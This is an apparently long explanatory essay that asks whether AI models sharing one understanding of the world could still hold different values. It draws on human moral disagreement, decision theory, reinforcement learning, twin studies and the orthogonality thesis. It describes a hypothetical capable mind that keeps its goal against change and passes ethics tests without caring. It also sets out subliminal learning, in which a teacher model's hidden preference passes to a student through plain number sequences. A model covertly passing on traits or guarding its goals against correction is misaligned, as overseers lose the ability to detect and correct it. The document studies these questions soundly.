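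One way to separate people's beliefs from their values is to ask what they would think if the facts were different. If someone approves of smacking children because it teaches them to behave, we can ask them about a case in which it teaches the child nothing. If they no longer approve, their approval depended on the belief. If they still approve, they may value punishment for its own sake, or they may not have taken the supposition seriously, since people often find it hard to set aside a firm belief for the sake of argument.

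Some of the questions in Falk and colleagues' survey avoid this problem by stating the facts in the question. To measure willingness to take risks, they offered people an imaginary choice between a sure payment and a draw with a 50% chance of a larger prize. The next question offered a larger sure payment to people who had chosen the draw and a smaller one to people who hadn't. After five questions, the researchers knew roughly what size of sure payment each person considered as good as the draw.

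Everyone knew the odds, so disagreement about them can't explain why people chose differently. The researchers also adjusted the sums to each country's median household income. But they couldn't adjust them to each person's income, and a sure payment means more to someone whose rent is due tomorrow.

Some economists would say that people who agree on the facts have similar basic tastes and choose differently almost entirely because their circumstances differ. For example, a person with savings can take a gamble that would ruin someone in debt. The same explanation covers acquired tastes, since someone who grew up listening to opera gets more out of it than someone who has never heard any. If these economists are right, there is little fundamental disagreement about values for the analogy with AI models to rely on.

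However, a defender of this view can always find another difference in circumstances. Income per person was about $25,000 in both Hong Kong and Canada in 2000, and about $50,000 in both by 2020. Over the same period, the gap between them in acceptance of homosexuality grew from 0.20 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, so income doesn't explain the gap. But a defender could still point to Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997, to schools, or to what people's parents thought. Used this way, the claim is more of a rule for doing economics than a finding about people. Twin studies, which suggest that genes contribute to differences in people's attitudes, also pose a problem for any explanation based on circumstances alone.

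People with identical tastes can also want incompatible things. If two mothers each want their own child to get the last place at a school, they want the same thing in one sense, but at most one of them can have it. Learning more about the school, or that they are psychologically alike, won't resolve the conflict. So even if the economists are right, the second premise could still be true of the outcomes people want.

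### Revenge and indifference

A better case for fundamental disagreement would be one that differences in factual belief or circumstances don't explain. Some philosophers have looked for one in cultures of honour, where people expect a man to answer an insult with violence. Two men might agree that an insult was only words and on what would happen if the insulted man threw a punch, yet disagree about whether he should.

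Falk and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they associate with Nisbett and Cohen. The idea is roughly that people who live by herding benefit from a reputation for hitting back, because herds are easy to steal. Countries that had large animals suitable for domestication tend to score higher on willingness to punish and take revenge, which Falk and colleagues call broadly in line with the hypothesis. But this is a correlation among a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways.

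If the hypothesis is true, honour may be a poor example of fundamental disagreement. The herder may want the same things as a man in a well-policed town, such as safety for his family, but have to get them differently. He would then value retaliation only as a means, and might lose interest in it if the police became reliable.

But the origin of a desire doesn't determine whether someone now wants the thing for its own sake. People who want revenge usually feel a strong desire to get even, without working out that a vengeful reputation would benefit them, and some act on it even when it will ruin everything else they care about. If a man would still want to hit back when nobody would ever know and it would deter no one, he wants revenge for its own sake. Some people surely would still want to, while others in the same position wouldn't. Showing this takes evidence about individuals, which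 surveys of national averages don't provide.

When someone is indifferent to suffering, it can also be hard to tell whether they have different values or haven't fully grasped the facts. Suppose two cooks agree that a lobster feels pain when they boil it alive. One takes this as a reason to stun it first, and the other doesn't care. Neither has anything to gain by skipping the stunning, because it is quick and cheap. This looks like a fundamental disagreement about values, but someone could object that the indifferent cook agrees only in words. Perhaps he has never properly imagined the pain, and would care if he did.

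That may well be true of some cooks. But to work as a general reply, it needs a test of whether someone has properly imagined the pain that doesn't depend on whether he starts to care. Otherwise, nobody could count as understanding suffering while remaining indifferent to it, and fundamental disagreement about cruelty would be impossible by definition. A fair test would be whether the cook can predict what the lobster will do, say what would reduce its pain, and recognise similar pain in other animals. If he can do all this and still doesn't care, it is hard to see what fact he is missing.

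### People who understand and don't care

Psychopathy is the clearest human example of how far values can differ between people who agree on the facts. It is a personality pattern marked by little empathy, little guilt and a willingness to exploit other people. A skilled swindler with these traits may know exactly which story will win a widow's trust and how she will feel when her savings are gone. Her best friend might predict the same things but would try to prevent the loss.

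It is less clear whether people with psychopathy understand morality as others do. Some experiments with moral dilemmas have found that they judge much as other people do, while others have found differences for certain dilemmas or certain groups of participants. Even answers like other people's are hard to interpret, because many participants are in prison, where they have good reason to give the approved answer, and because someone can learn which acts people call wrong without grasping why.

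They may also not know what some feelings are like. A person who has hardly ever felt guilt might know what guilty people do without knowing how guilt feels, much as a colour-blind driver knows which traffic light means stop without seeing that it is red. If so, the swindler and the friend don't have quite the same understanding of the widow's situation. But a world model is for making predictions, and the swindler can predict what the widow will do without this knowledge.

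People with psychopathy, people with autism and people with neither vary greatly in the strength of their social drives, such as guilt, affection, pride and the wish for revenge. Yet people in all three groups can be intelligent and carry out difficult plans. General competence evidently does not require a particular set of social drives.

Autism and psychopathy also show that understanding what other people feel can be separate from caring about it. An autistic man may not notice that a friend is upset but be anxious to help once someone tells him, because he already cared and lacked only the information. A man with psychopathy may notice at once and see a chance to take advantage, so telling him what his friend feels would give him no new information.

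However, competent people don't necessarily share a world model. Two people can each run a successful company while having quite different ideas about how the world works. To show that drives and understanding are independent, researchers would have to compare what people with different drives predict, question by question, and not only how well they do in life. Studying people with different drives also reveals little about ordinary disagreement, since most people who argue about taxes or euthanasia have normal social drives.

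### How much of the premise survives

Surveys suggest that most people value kindness, freedom and fairness, and place little value on power. The premise that final values differ widely is therefore too strong if it means that most people care about completely different things. People do disagree about how much each value matters, and about which acts and people it covers. Some of this disagreement would disappear if they shared the same beliefs or lived in the same circumstances, but nobody has measured how much.

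The weakest version of the comparison, though, needs only one clear case of two people who agree on the facts but differ in their values. A man who wants revenge even when it serves no purpose and a man who doesn't are a plausible example, and so are a swindler and a friend. These cases rest partly on judgement, because no experiment can give two people exactly the same beliefs. But anyone who thinks the swindler and the friend differ only in their beliefs has to suppose that learning some undiscovered fact would make the swindler kind.

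Whether values differ widely also depends on what is at stake. Weights of 0.60 and 0.55 are close, but they still put the neighbours on opposite sides of a vote. In a town where each person has one vote, this leaves the loser only slightly worse off. The loser might be much worse off if one neighbour could remake the whole world to suit the larger weight.

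## How can the same understanding of the world serve different goals?

The neighbours reached opposite votes by applying different weights to the same forecasts. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, builds this separation into its central formula. To evaluate an act, an agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its utility, a number for how much the agent prefers it, and adds up the results:

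EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o).

Here EU(A) is the expected utility of act A, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The probabilities represent what the agent expects and the utilities represent what it wants, and either can change while the other stays the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose two walkers both think there is a 60% chance of rain. Both would most like to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, then to stay dry with one, and last to get wet. The first walker gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. The second walker gives them 8, 4 and 2. Taking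 the umbrella is worth 4 to him, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he leaves it. They agree about the chance of rain and rank the outcomes in the same order, but they choose differently because getting wet, relative to carrying an umbrella, bothers him less than it bothers her.

This shows that an agent with separate beliefs and desires is a coherent idea. It doesn't show that brains or neural networks work this way, and expected utility theory is often wrong about what people will choose.

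### The same matrix with different rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a similar formula for agents that make many decisions in a row. Unlike a final value, "value" here is a technical term for the total reward an agent can expect from some state onwards, with later rewards counting for less.

Imagine two cats in a house with a hall, a kitchen and a garden. They have the same habits: from the hall they always go to the kitchen, from the kitchen they go to the garden, and once in the garden they stay there. Each step of delay halves what a reward is worth to them, so the discount, γ, is 0.5. The matrix P holds the probability of moving from each place to each other place, and r lists the reward in each place. The value of every place is then

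V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The terms of the sum are the reward now, the reward one step later, the reward two steps later, and so on. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals learn about several kinds of reward, derives the formula in this way. The part in front of r is the successor matrix, M. For a cat starting in any one place, it gives the number of steps the cat will spend in each place, with later steps counting for less.

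| Starting in | Hall | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A cat starts in the hall, which counts as 1. After one step it is in the kitchen, which counts as 0.5. From the second step on it is in the garden, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 0.5 in total.

Suppose the first cat cares only about food and gets a reward of 10 in the kitchen, so r = (0, 10, 0). Multiplying by M gives values of 5 for the hall, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden. The second cat cares only about sunshine and gets a reward of 4 in the garden, so r = (0, 0, 4), and its values are 2, 4 and 8. The garden is the worst place for the first cat and the best for the second, although both use the same matrix. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the general idea as separating the environment's dynamics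 from the goals, which lets an agent quickly work out new values when its goal changes.

But M also depends on the cats' policy. The hungry cat would do better to stay in the kitchen, where it would collect 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 in total, instead of 10. M doesn't show this because it is calculated for a cat that always leaves. A survey called *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this dependence as one of the method's two main limits, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that the successor matrix alone isn't enough to find the best policy after the reward changes. To find a better policy, the cat has to know where it could go from each room, including places it never goes. It can then plan a new route and calculate a new matrix.

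Agents with different goals can therefore fully share the knowledge of what each action would lead to, which Zhu writes as p(s′ | s, a, e). They needn't agree about what will happen to them. Once the hungry cat has replanned, it correctly expects to spend the afternoon in the kitchen, while the other cat correctly expects to spend it in the garden.

According to Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, many behavioural and neural findings suggest that people and animals use something like the successor matrix, though how they learn it is still unclear. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that, as the cats' example would predict, experiments have found that people have difficulty adjusting when the routes between states change or when they need a new policy. Human knowledge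 is thus partly knowledge of how to get what one usually wants, and a person who suddenly wanted something else would have to relearn some of it.

Engineers have built AI agents that learn about the world first and receive a goal afterwards. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes "behavioural foundation models", which train in one fixed environment without rewards. They learn many policies, so when someone supplies a reward function, they can immediately produce a roughly optimal policy for it. These policies are often slightly worse than the best available. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), researchers improved them by 10–40% with a few tens of practice attempts.

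The models also have to identify the goal. Bagot (2026) points out in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* that existing methods rely on a prepared list of states and their rewards. If the reward is a person's reaction, nobody can write that list beforehand, so the agent has to try different actions and observe how the person reacts. Even so, these models show that one body of knowledge can serve many goals, at least within a single environment and when someone else chooses the goal.

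### Byrnes's account of the brain

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain contains a similar division. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, starts out producing signals no more useful than chance and becomes useful only through learning. This part, which he calls the learning subsystem, builds the world model and makes plans. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which works from birth and supplies innate rewards.

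According to Byrnes, genes provide the cortex's learning rules and large-scale wiring, but not what it will learn.

The magazine Asterisk explains Byrnes's idea by comparing humans with squirrels. The learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure, yet humans learn to deceive one another and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Byrnes attributes this difference to the steering subsystem, which rewards different things in each species. For instance, it directs a human baby's attention to faces and voices, and a young squirrel's to acorns.

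The example supports a slightly different claim from the one in the analogy, because squirrels and people share a way of learning but not an understanding of the world. A squirrel knows nothing about mortgages, and most people couldn't find a buried acorn a month later. Different rewards led the two species to different knowledge as well as different goals. Two people who differ in how strongly they feel guilt or affection fit the analogy better, because they do learn about much the same world.

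Byrnes also has to explain how a steering subsystem with no concept of a colleague can make someone ashamed of a mistake in front of one. He proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because it detects a little danger in a basically safe situation. One of these circuits learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. As the child's world model grows, the same circuit can respond to more abstract mixtures of danger and safety, until a pun or an awkward silence makes the person laugh.

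Some of this is well-supported neuroscience. The activity of certain dopamine neurons largely matches reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can have many specialised teaching signals.

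The overall division is Byrnes's own synthesis, and Asterisk's largely favourable article calls it "far from validated in its details". The Thought Assessors are the most speculative part. Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists would accept that most of the brain learns from scratch. He expects some researchers who model the brain as a network to agree, and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the mind contains many innate modules, to disagree strongly. Evidence from newborns could help settle the question but is hard to interpret. For example, researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

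If Byrnes is right, people's final values still depend on their world models as well as their innate rewards. A woman can want to be a respected scientist for its own sake only if she has learned what a scientist is. The innate reward might be as simple as feeling good when others look up to her, and in another century the same reward might have led her to want to be a respected abbess.

### The orthogonality thesis

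Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the orthogonality thesis in *Orthogonality*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person works out how to make cubes efficiently and keeps going even though cubes are boring. They argue that the same calculations could exist in a different mind that connects them directly to its actions, so that it makes cubes without wanting the money or anything else. Such a mind would choose whichever option leads to the most cubes, even when deciding whether to change its goal, so it wouldn't reflect on its life and choose something more meaningful.

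The argument assumes that the calculations don't depend on the cube-maker's other motives. This assumption seems safe for cutting metal but less safe for harder work. A good engineer may solve difficult problems partly because she finds them interesting, and a learner that begins with no knowledge may need some curiosity to acquire any. This probably rules out a few combinations of goals and abilities. But a mind could be curious because curiosity leads to better ways of making cubes, or curious for its own sake and still not care about people.

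Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, don't take the thesis to mean that every goal is equally easy to give a system. They think current methods favour strange and unintended goals, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

The cube argument applies equally well to kindness. A con artist may be very good at working out what would comfort a lonely person, because lonely people trust whoever comforts them. A mind that comforts people for their own sake could use the same calculations. So although the orthogonality thesis is a reason not to rely on intelligence to produce good values, it gives no reason to think that intelligent systems with good values are impossible or even rare.

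### Knowing a value and holding it

To predict the vote on the congestion charge, an AI model would need some idea of how much weight each neighbour gives to children's health and to low-paid workers. It can represent both the woman's weights and the man's. But if it had a vote of its own, it couldn't follow both, since one set leads to a vote for the charge and the other to a vote against it. Representing a value must therefore be different from holding it. Otherwise, any model that understood both neighbours would have incompatible goals.

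Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent cube-maker could do very well in a written ethics exam. It could also predict exactly which jokes a person would find funny, without being amused by any of them. In the same way, a human swindler can know how a widow will feel about losing her savings and still take them.

Human values are distinct from their inputs, the things in the world that people care about, such as children, health and liberty. People who share the concept of liberty can still disagree about why it matters and how much safety is worth giving up for it. They need to share the concept to some extent to have this disagreement, because otherwise they would be talking about different things.

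An AI model is more likely to pick up the inputs just by learning about the world. Children exist and behave in distinctive ways whatever anyone thinks of them, so a system that predicts the world well will probably have a concept of a child. But the traffic forecasts don't imply that children's health deserves a weight of 0.60 rather than 0.55. The weight the woman gives it is a fact about her, which a system can learn like any other fact about her.

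If models' representations converge on human concepts, developers will have a better vocabulary for specifying goals, but they will still have to make the models act on those goals.

### Systems that mix knowledge and goals

The argument so far has mostly relied on agents that store their knowledge and goals separately. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* objects that many learned systems don't work like this. In an agent that fully separates the two, a planner uses the world model to predict each plan's outcome and the reward function to rank the outcomes. The rest of the agent still works if the reward function is replaced. But planning every step from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation.

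Learning a policy directly often takes less computation. Suppose a third cat never learns how the rooms connect. It learns by trial and error to turn left in the hall, because turning left has led to food. The cat finds its dinner quickly and without planning, but if it starts to want sunshine, "turn left in the hall" is no help. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the planner's approach direct optimisation. It calls the third cat's approach amortised optimisation, because the system does the heavy computation once, during training, and reuses the result.

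*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two claims people might mean by "orthogonality". One is that engineers could design a capable system for any goal, and the other is that a finished system could switch to any goal while running. The essay objects to the second claim, and a commenter replied that the orthogonality thesis was only ever about what is possible. For example, someone might still be able to build a chess program that plays to lose, even if a program built to win can't switch to that goal.

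The objection does weaken the analogy in another way. If training gives each model only the knowledge that serves its own goal, models with different goals may understand the world in ways that overlap only partly, as a bat and a bee do.

*Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a small example in which an agent must reach the right-hand column of a grid. One way to simplify the grid is to treat all the squares in a column as the same, which preserves the distance to the reward. Another is to treat every square as the same, because the best move is always to go right. Either is enough to find the best policy. But if the goal moves to the middle column, an agent that used the first simplification can reuse what it learned, while an agent that used the second can't tell whether to go left or right, because it never learned to distinguish the columns.

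As the experiment with city coordinates suggested, this problem is worst for agents with one narrow task. One commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* argued that models with very broad training have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have. The commenter guessed that some of this flexibility survives later training with rewards. For language models, then, the objection affects the range of possible goals more than whether goals can be separated from knowledge. A model might campaign equally well for or against the congestion charge, but be much less capable if its goal were to count grains of sand.

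### Values that change as understanding improves

A more radical objection is the obliqueness thesis. Its supporters think that values tend to change as an agent understands more, so intelligence and values don't vary independently. But they also think that sufficiently intelligent agents don't all end up with the same values.

The same understanding of the world can serve different goals partly because people express their values in terms of what they think exists. Suppose a man wants above all to please his grandmother's ghost, then studies the subject and stops believing in ghosts. He can't work out from his old value what to do next. He might start to care about her memory or his living relatives, or he might lose interest. Perhaps he had always wanted to honour his grandmother and only his beliefs changed, but it is hard to see how anyone could check, especially if he would have denied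 it while he still believed in ghosts.

People also change their values when they notice that two things are more alike than they had thought. Someone who cares about dogs but not pigs may learn that pigs suffer in much the same way and begin to care about both. Learning caused this change in values, but the change seems to depend on already caring about suffering in dogs, since the cube-maker could learn the same fact about pigs and keep making cubes.

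Another argument for obliqueness is that an agent's choices don't reveal which part of them comes from its beliefs and which from its values. The first walker thought rain had a 60% chance, and her expected utilities were 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. A third walker might think the chance is 75% and also have different utilities. If it rains, carrying an umbrella has a utility of 4 for her and getting wet has a utility of 0. If it stays dry, carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 and having her hands free has a utility of 16. Her expected utility is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 16 = 4 for leaving it. These match the first walker's expected utilities, even though the two walkers have different beliefs and different desires.

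Someone who only watched the two women leave the house couldn't tell them apart. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory similarly allows certain changes to an agent's probabilities if the utilities change with them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Researchers therefore need to measure forecasts separately from choices to find out whether two agents share a world model. They can ask each walker how likely rain is, but this works only if both answer honestly.

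Obliqueness casts doubt on the assumption that an agent's final values stay fixed while it learns. Two models with the same goals today might develop different goals as they learn more, even if they learn exactly the same facts, because each would revise its values from a slightly different starting point. Since obliqueness doesn't predict that values converge, it doesn't support the hope that AI models will come to share good values just by understanding the world.

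## What do shared genes hold constant among people?

In decision theory, an agent can have any utilities. People's values vary less than that, probably partly because people inherit largely the same genes. Researchers who study the inheritance of values mostly look at the genes that differ between people, because only those could help explain why neighbours vote differently on a congestion charge. The genes that everyone shares matter more for the comparison with AI models.

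### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. *Genetics and Learning* explains that classic twin studies compare how similar the twins are in each kind of pair. Each pair usually grows up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they value tradition, for example, genes are a likely reason.

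Falconer's formulas, named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer, divide the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A goes with genetic differences, C with the environment that twins share, and E with everything else, including errors in measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. Their correlations should therefore be

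r(identical) = A + C
r(fraternal) = ½A + C,

which gives

A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]
C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)
E = 1 − r(identical).

Suppose, using invented figures, that identical twins correlate at 0.5 for valuing tradition and fraternal twins at 0.3. Then A is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, C is (2 × 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.1, and E is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A is the heritability, the share of a trait's variation within one population that is associated with genetic differences.

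Some real data fit the formulas well. In *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, scores for cooperativeness correlated at 0.59 in 423 identical pairs and 0.40 in 408 fraternal pairs. The genetic share was 0.38, the shared environment 0.21 and the rest 0.41. Even with more than 800 pairs, the genetic share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.57.

The most common criticism of twin studies is that people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Suppose the true genetic share is 0.3 and the shared environment is 0.15. The correlations should be 0.45 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins, but more similar treatment raises the identical twins' correlation to 0.50. The formula doubles the difference between the two correlations, so it gives a genetic share of 0.4 instead of 0.3.

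The formulas also assume that the twins' parents are no more alike genetically than any two strangers. But couples often agree about politics. If their views are partly genetic, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas underestimate the genetic share. So the errors can go in either direction.

A third assumption is that the effects of genes simply add up. For persistence, the correlation was 0.56 between identical Swedish twins and 0.11 between fraternal ones. Falconer's formulas would then give a genetic share of 0.90 and a shared-environment share of −0.34, but a share can't be negative. The researchers' model put the genetic share at 0.52 and the shared environment at zero. The fraternal correlation may have come out low by chance, or because persistence depends on combinations of genes that only identical twins are sure to share.

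Even an accurate heritability estimate doesn't explain how genes have their effect. A boy who is small for genetic reasons might get bullied and come to value revenge. Falconer's formulas would count this value as genetic, although he wouldn't have learned it at a gentler school. *Missing compared to what?* recounts how a group of twin researchers found strong genetic effects on four measures of personality. One of the researchers wrote 24 years later that the structure of personality was not "the immediate consequence of either genetic or environmental organizing factors".

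### Twin results for values, politics and morality

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes contribute to differences in people's values.

Studies that include parents can also test why values run in families. *Parent–Child Transmission of Values* (2016) points out that upbringing and shared genes could both make relatives alike. According to the blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017), the researchers studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, along with 388 mothers and 249 fathers. Parents and children resembled each other mainly because they shared genes. But the largest source of differences in values was the environment that family members don't share, which could include friends, teachers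 and luck. This category could also include the effect of careless answers.

Political views are among the longest-studied values. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reviews studies that scored people's conservatism from their opinions on a list of topics. In a large Australian sample, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. A study of 30,000 twins and relatives in Virginia estimated heritability at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. Among twins who grew up apart, the estimate was 0.56. This helps answer the criticism about similar treatment because different parents raised each twin, although the adoptive homes may still have been similar.

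Another study in that review covered twins aged 9 to 75 and found signs of genetic influence on conservatism only after the age of 20. The twins' genes were the same before and after that age, so heritability isn't a fixed property of a trait. It depends on people's age and circumstances.

The evidence is less consistent for moral judgement. Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral views rest on at least five basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. An early twin study found little evidence that these concerns are heritable, though a review on the website The Righteous Mind objected that the study's first round had measured them badly. *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2022) later reported strong heritability from two studies with 2,020 participants in total. Differences in measurement may explain the conflict, but they also let researchers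 favour whichever questionnaire gives the result they expected.

Utilitarian attitudes show a similar pattern. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes research by Bates on 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58% for the view that everyone's well-being counts equally, and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Both figures fall within the typical range for psychological traits. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* puts that range at 30–60% for genes, and at less than 15% for the shared environment.

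Genes also seem to link attitudes that look separate. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that political personality shares some genetic influences with altruism and trust in other people.

Yet identical twins who grow up together still disagree a good deal. If conservatism follows a bell curve and twins' scores correlate at 0.60, then in about three pairs out of ten, one twin is more conservative than average and the other is less. For pairs of strangers, it would be five in ten. The same genes and home therefore don't fix a person's values, which supports the premise that final values can vary a lot among similar minds.

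### Ten fingers

Genes cause people to grow ten fingers, but the heritability of finger number is close to zero. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which 30 have lost a finger in an accident and one was born with an extra finger because of a rare gene. Only one of the 31 people who don't have ten fingers differs for genetic reasons, so the heritability is about 3%. If the next generation had no accidents, the heritability would rise to 100%, even though nobody's genes had changed.

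Heritability is the genetic variation in a trait divided by the total variation. A gene that everyone carries adds nothing to either number, however important it is. Genes can therefore be essential to forming hands even if the number of fingers has a heritability of only 3%.

The same could be true of caring about pain or children. Twin studies can show how much of the difference between devoted and neglectful fathers is associated with differences in their genes, but not why fathers care about their children at all, because no study includes people who lack the genes that all humans share. If those shared genes help to make people dislike pain, enjoy company and protect the young, then they have influenced every person in every survey of values.

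Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that the smell of excrement repels people but attracts dung flies. Nothing about the chemicals themselves makes the smell good or bad. A researcher could measure differences in disgust among a million people without discovering that some animals like the smell.

An AI model has no genes, so it lacks whatever genes contribute to people's values. It might get something similar in another way, but if it doesn't, human disagreement can't show what it would value.

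### The psychological unity of humankind

Tooby and Cosmides argue that everyone has the same complex psychological machinery and that inherited differences are mostly matters of degree. Stomachs, for example, vary in size and shape but share a basic design and connect to the same organs. Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of minds, and call the traits in which people differ genetically "an unrepresentative subset" of human characteristics.

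Their argument starts from the fact that complex machinery needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents, so if people had different designs, their children would often inherit parts that don't fit. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky gives the example of machinery that needs six genes. If each gene is present in only 10% of people, independently of the others, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Almost nobody would have the working machinery, so natural selection could hardly favour it. It has to develop gradually, with each new gene spreading among people who nearly all have the earlier ones. People can therefore differ in small ways while sharing the same complex machinery, just as one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another though both have wings.

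Yudkowsky concludes that people must be "very nearly clones", except where selection has favoured different traits in men and women. As evidence, he cites anthropologists' lists of things found in every known culture, such as jokes, promises, sexual jealousy and the same facial expressions for joy and fear.

Several readers thought he had overstated the case. One pointed out that selection can favour a new gene even if its partner is far from universal. If 20% of people have the partner, and the new gene does no harm without it, selection can still favour the new gene, but only a fifth as strongly. Another suggested that a population could contain several rare personality types, each of which does well only while it remains rare. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* presents an argument from the book *The 10,000 Year Explosion* that even if humans have had no time to evolve complex new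 machinery recently, small genetic changes can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

The last point matters most for values. Guilt might depend on the same machinery in everyone but be very weak in some people. That would be only a difference of degree biologically, but it could be enough to explain the difference between the swindler and the widow's friend.

A more basic objection is that shared machinery may constrain values less than Tooby and Cosmides suppose. In the philosopher David Buller's summary, their school holds that the mind consists of "hundreds or thousands" of specialised devices, each evolved to solve a particular problem. Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, reject the idea that natural selection has programmed much or most of human behaviour into the genome. They also deny that early humans all lived in the same environment, which would have posed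 the same problems for everyone. If they are right, genes might supply a flexible ability to learn and a few simple drives, and culture would supply the rest of what people value.

Tooby and Cosmides can accept some of this. They expect the same innate psychology to produce different attitudes in different circumstances, so large disagreements over divorce or obedience don't refute them. But this also makes their view harder to test, because it can be made to fit both agreement and disagreement between cultures.

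The case for shared innate machinery seems strong for sight, hunger and fear, and weaker for anything as specific as a view about fairness. But even a few simple drives could greatly affect people's values. If innate rewards make a baby attend to faces and feel distress when alone, the values it later learns will develop from those beginnings, whether it grows up in Canada or Pakistan. We can learn from human cultures how far values can vary from that starting point, but not how far they would vary from a different one.

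### What do AI models share?

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, is probably the closest thing in AI to the body plan that human genes produce. Many language models have similar architectures. But sharing an architecture is more like sharing the brain's layered structure than sharing human drives. An architecture by itself contains no preference for company over solitude, and the same one can learn to predict the weather or write poems.

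A network also has starting weights, the strengths of its connections before training, which developers usually set at random. Two networks with the same random starting weights share something as detailed as a genome, but selection never shaped it, so there is no reason for it to favour kindness or anything else.

Two assistants built on the same base model have much more in common than identical twins do. They are more like two people who were a single person until last year and share all the memories from before then. They begin post-training with the same knowledge, the same associations and whatever preferences the base model had, though they can still develop different characters during it.

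### Passing on a preference through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggests how much a shared base model might matter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls. They give it a list of numbers such as 192, 437 and 362, and ask it to continue the list. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls. After training, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

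Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. As a toy example, suppose a model has two weights. Raising the first by 1 strengthens the model's preference for owls and raises its number output by 1. Raising the second by 1 raises the number output by 2 and has no effect on the preference for owls. The teacher's first weight is 1 higher than the student's, so the teacher's number output is also 1 higher.

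Training the student to match the numbers changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The first weight rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, which raises the output by 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. The student now gives the right numbers, and its preference for owls has also increased slightly. In a student with different starting weights, raising the weight for owls might lower the number output. The same training would then reduce that weight by 0.2 and weaken the student's preference for owls.

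In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, preferences did not pass between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation. It treats the teacher's preference as a direction in the model's internal activity and finds that part of this direction is specific to each model. Numbers that push one model towards owls would therefore push another less reliably.

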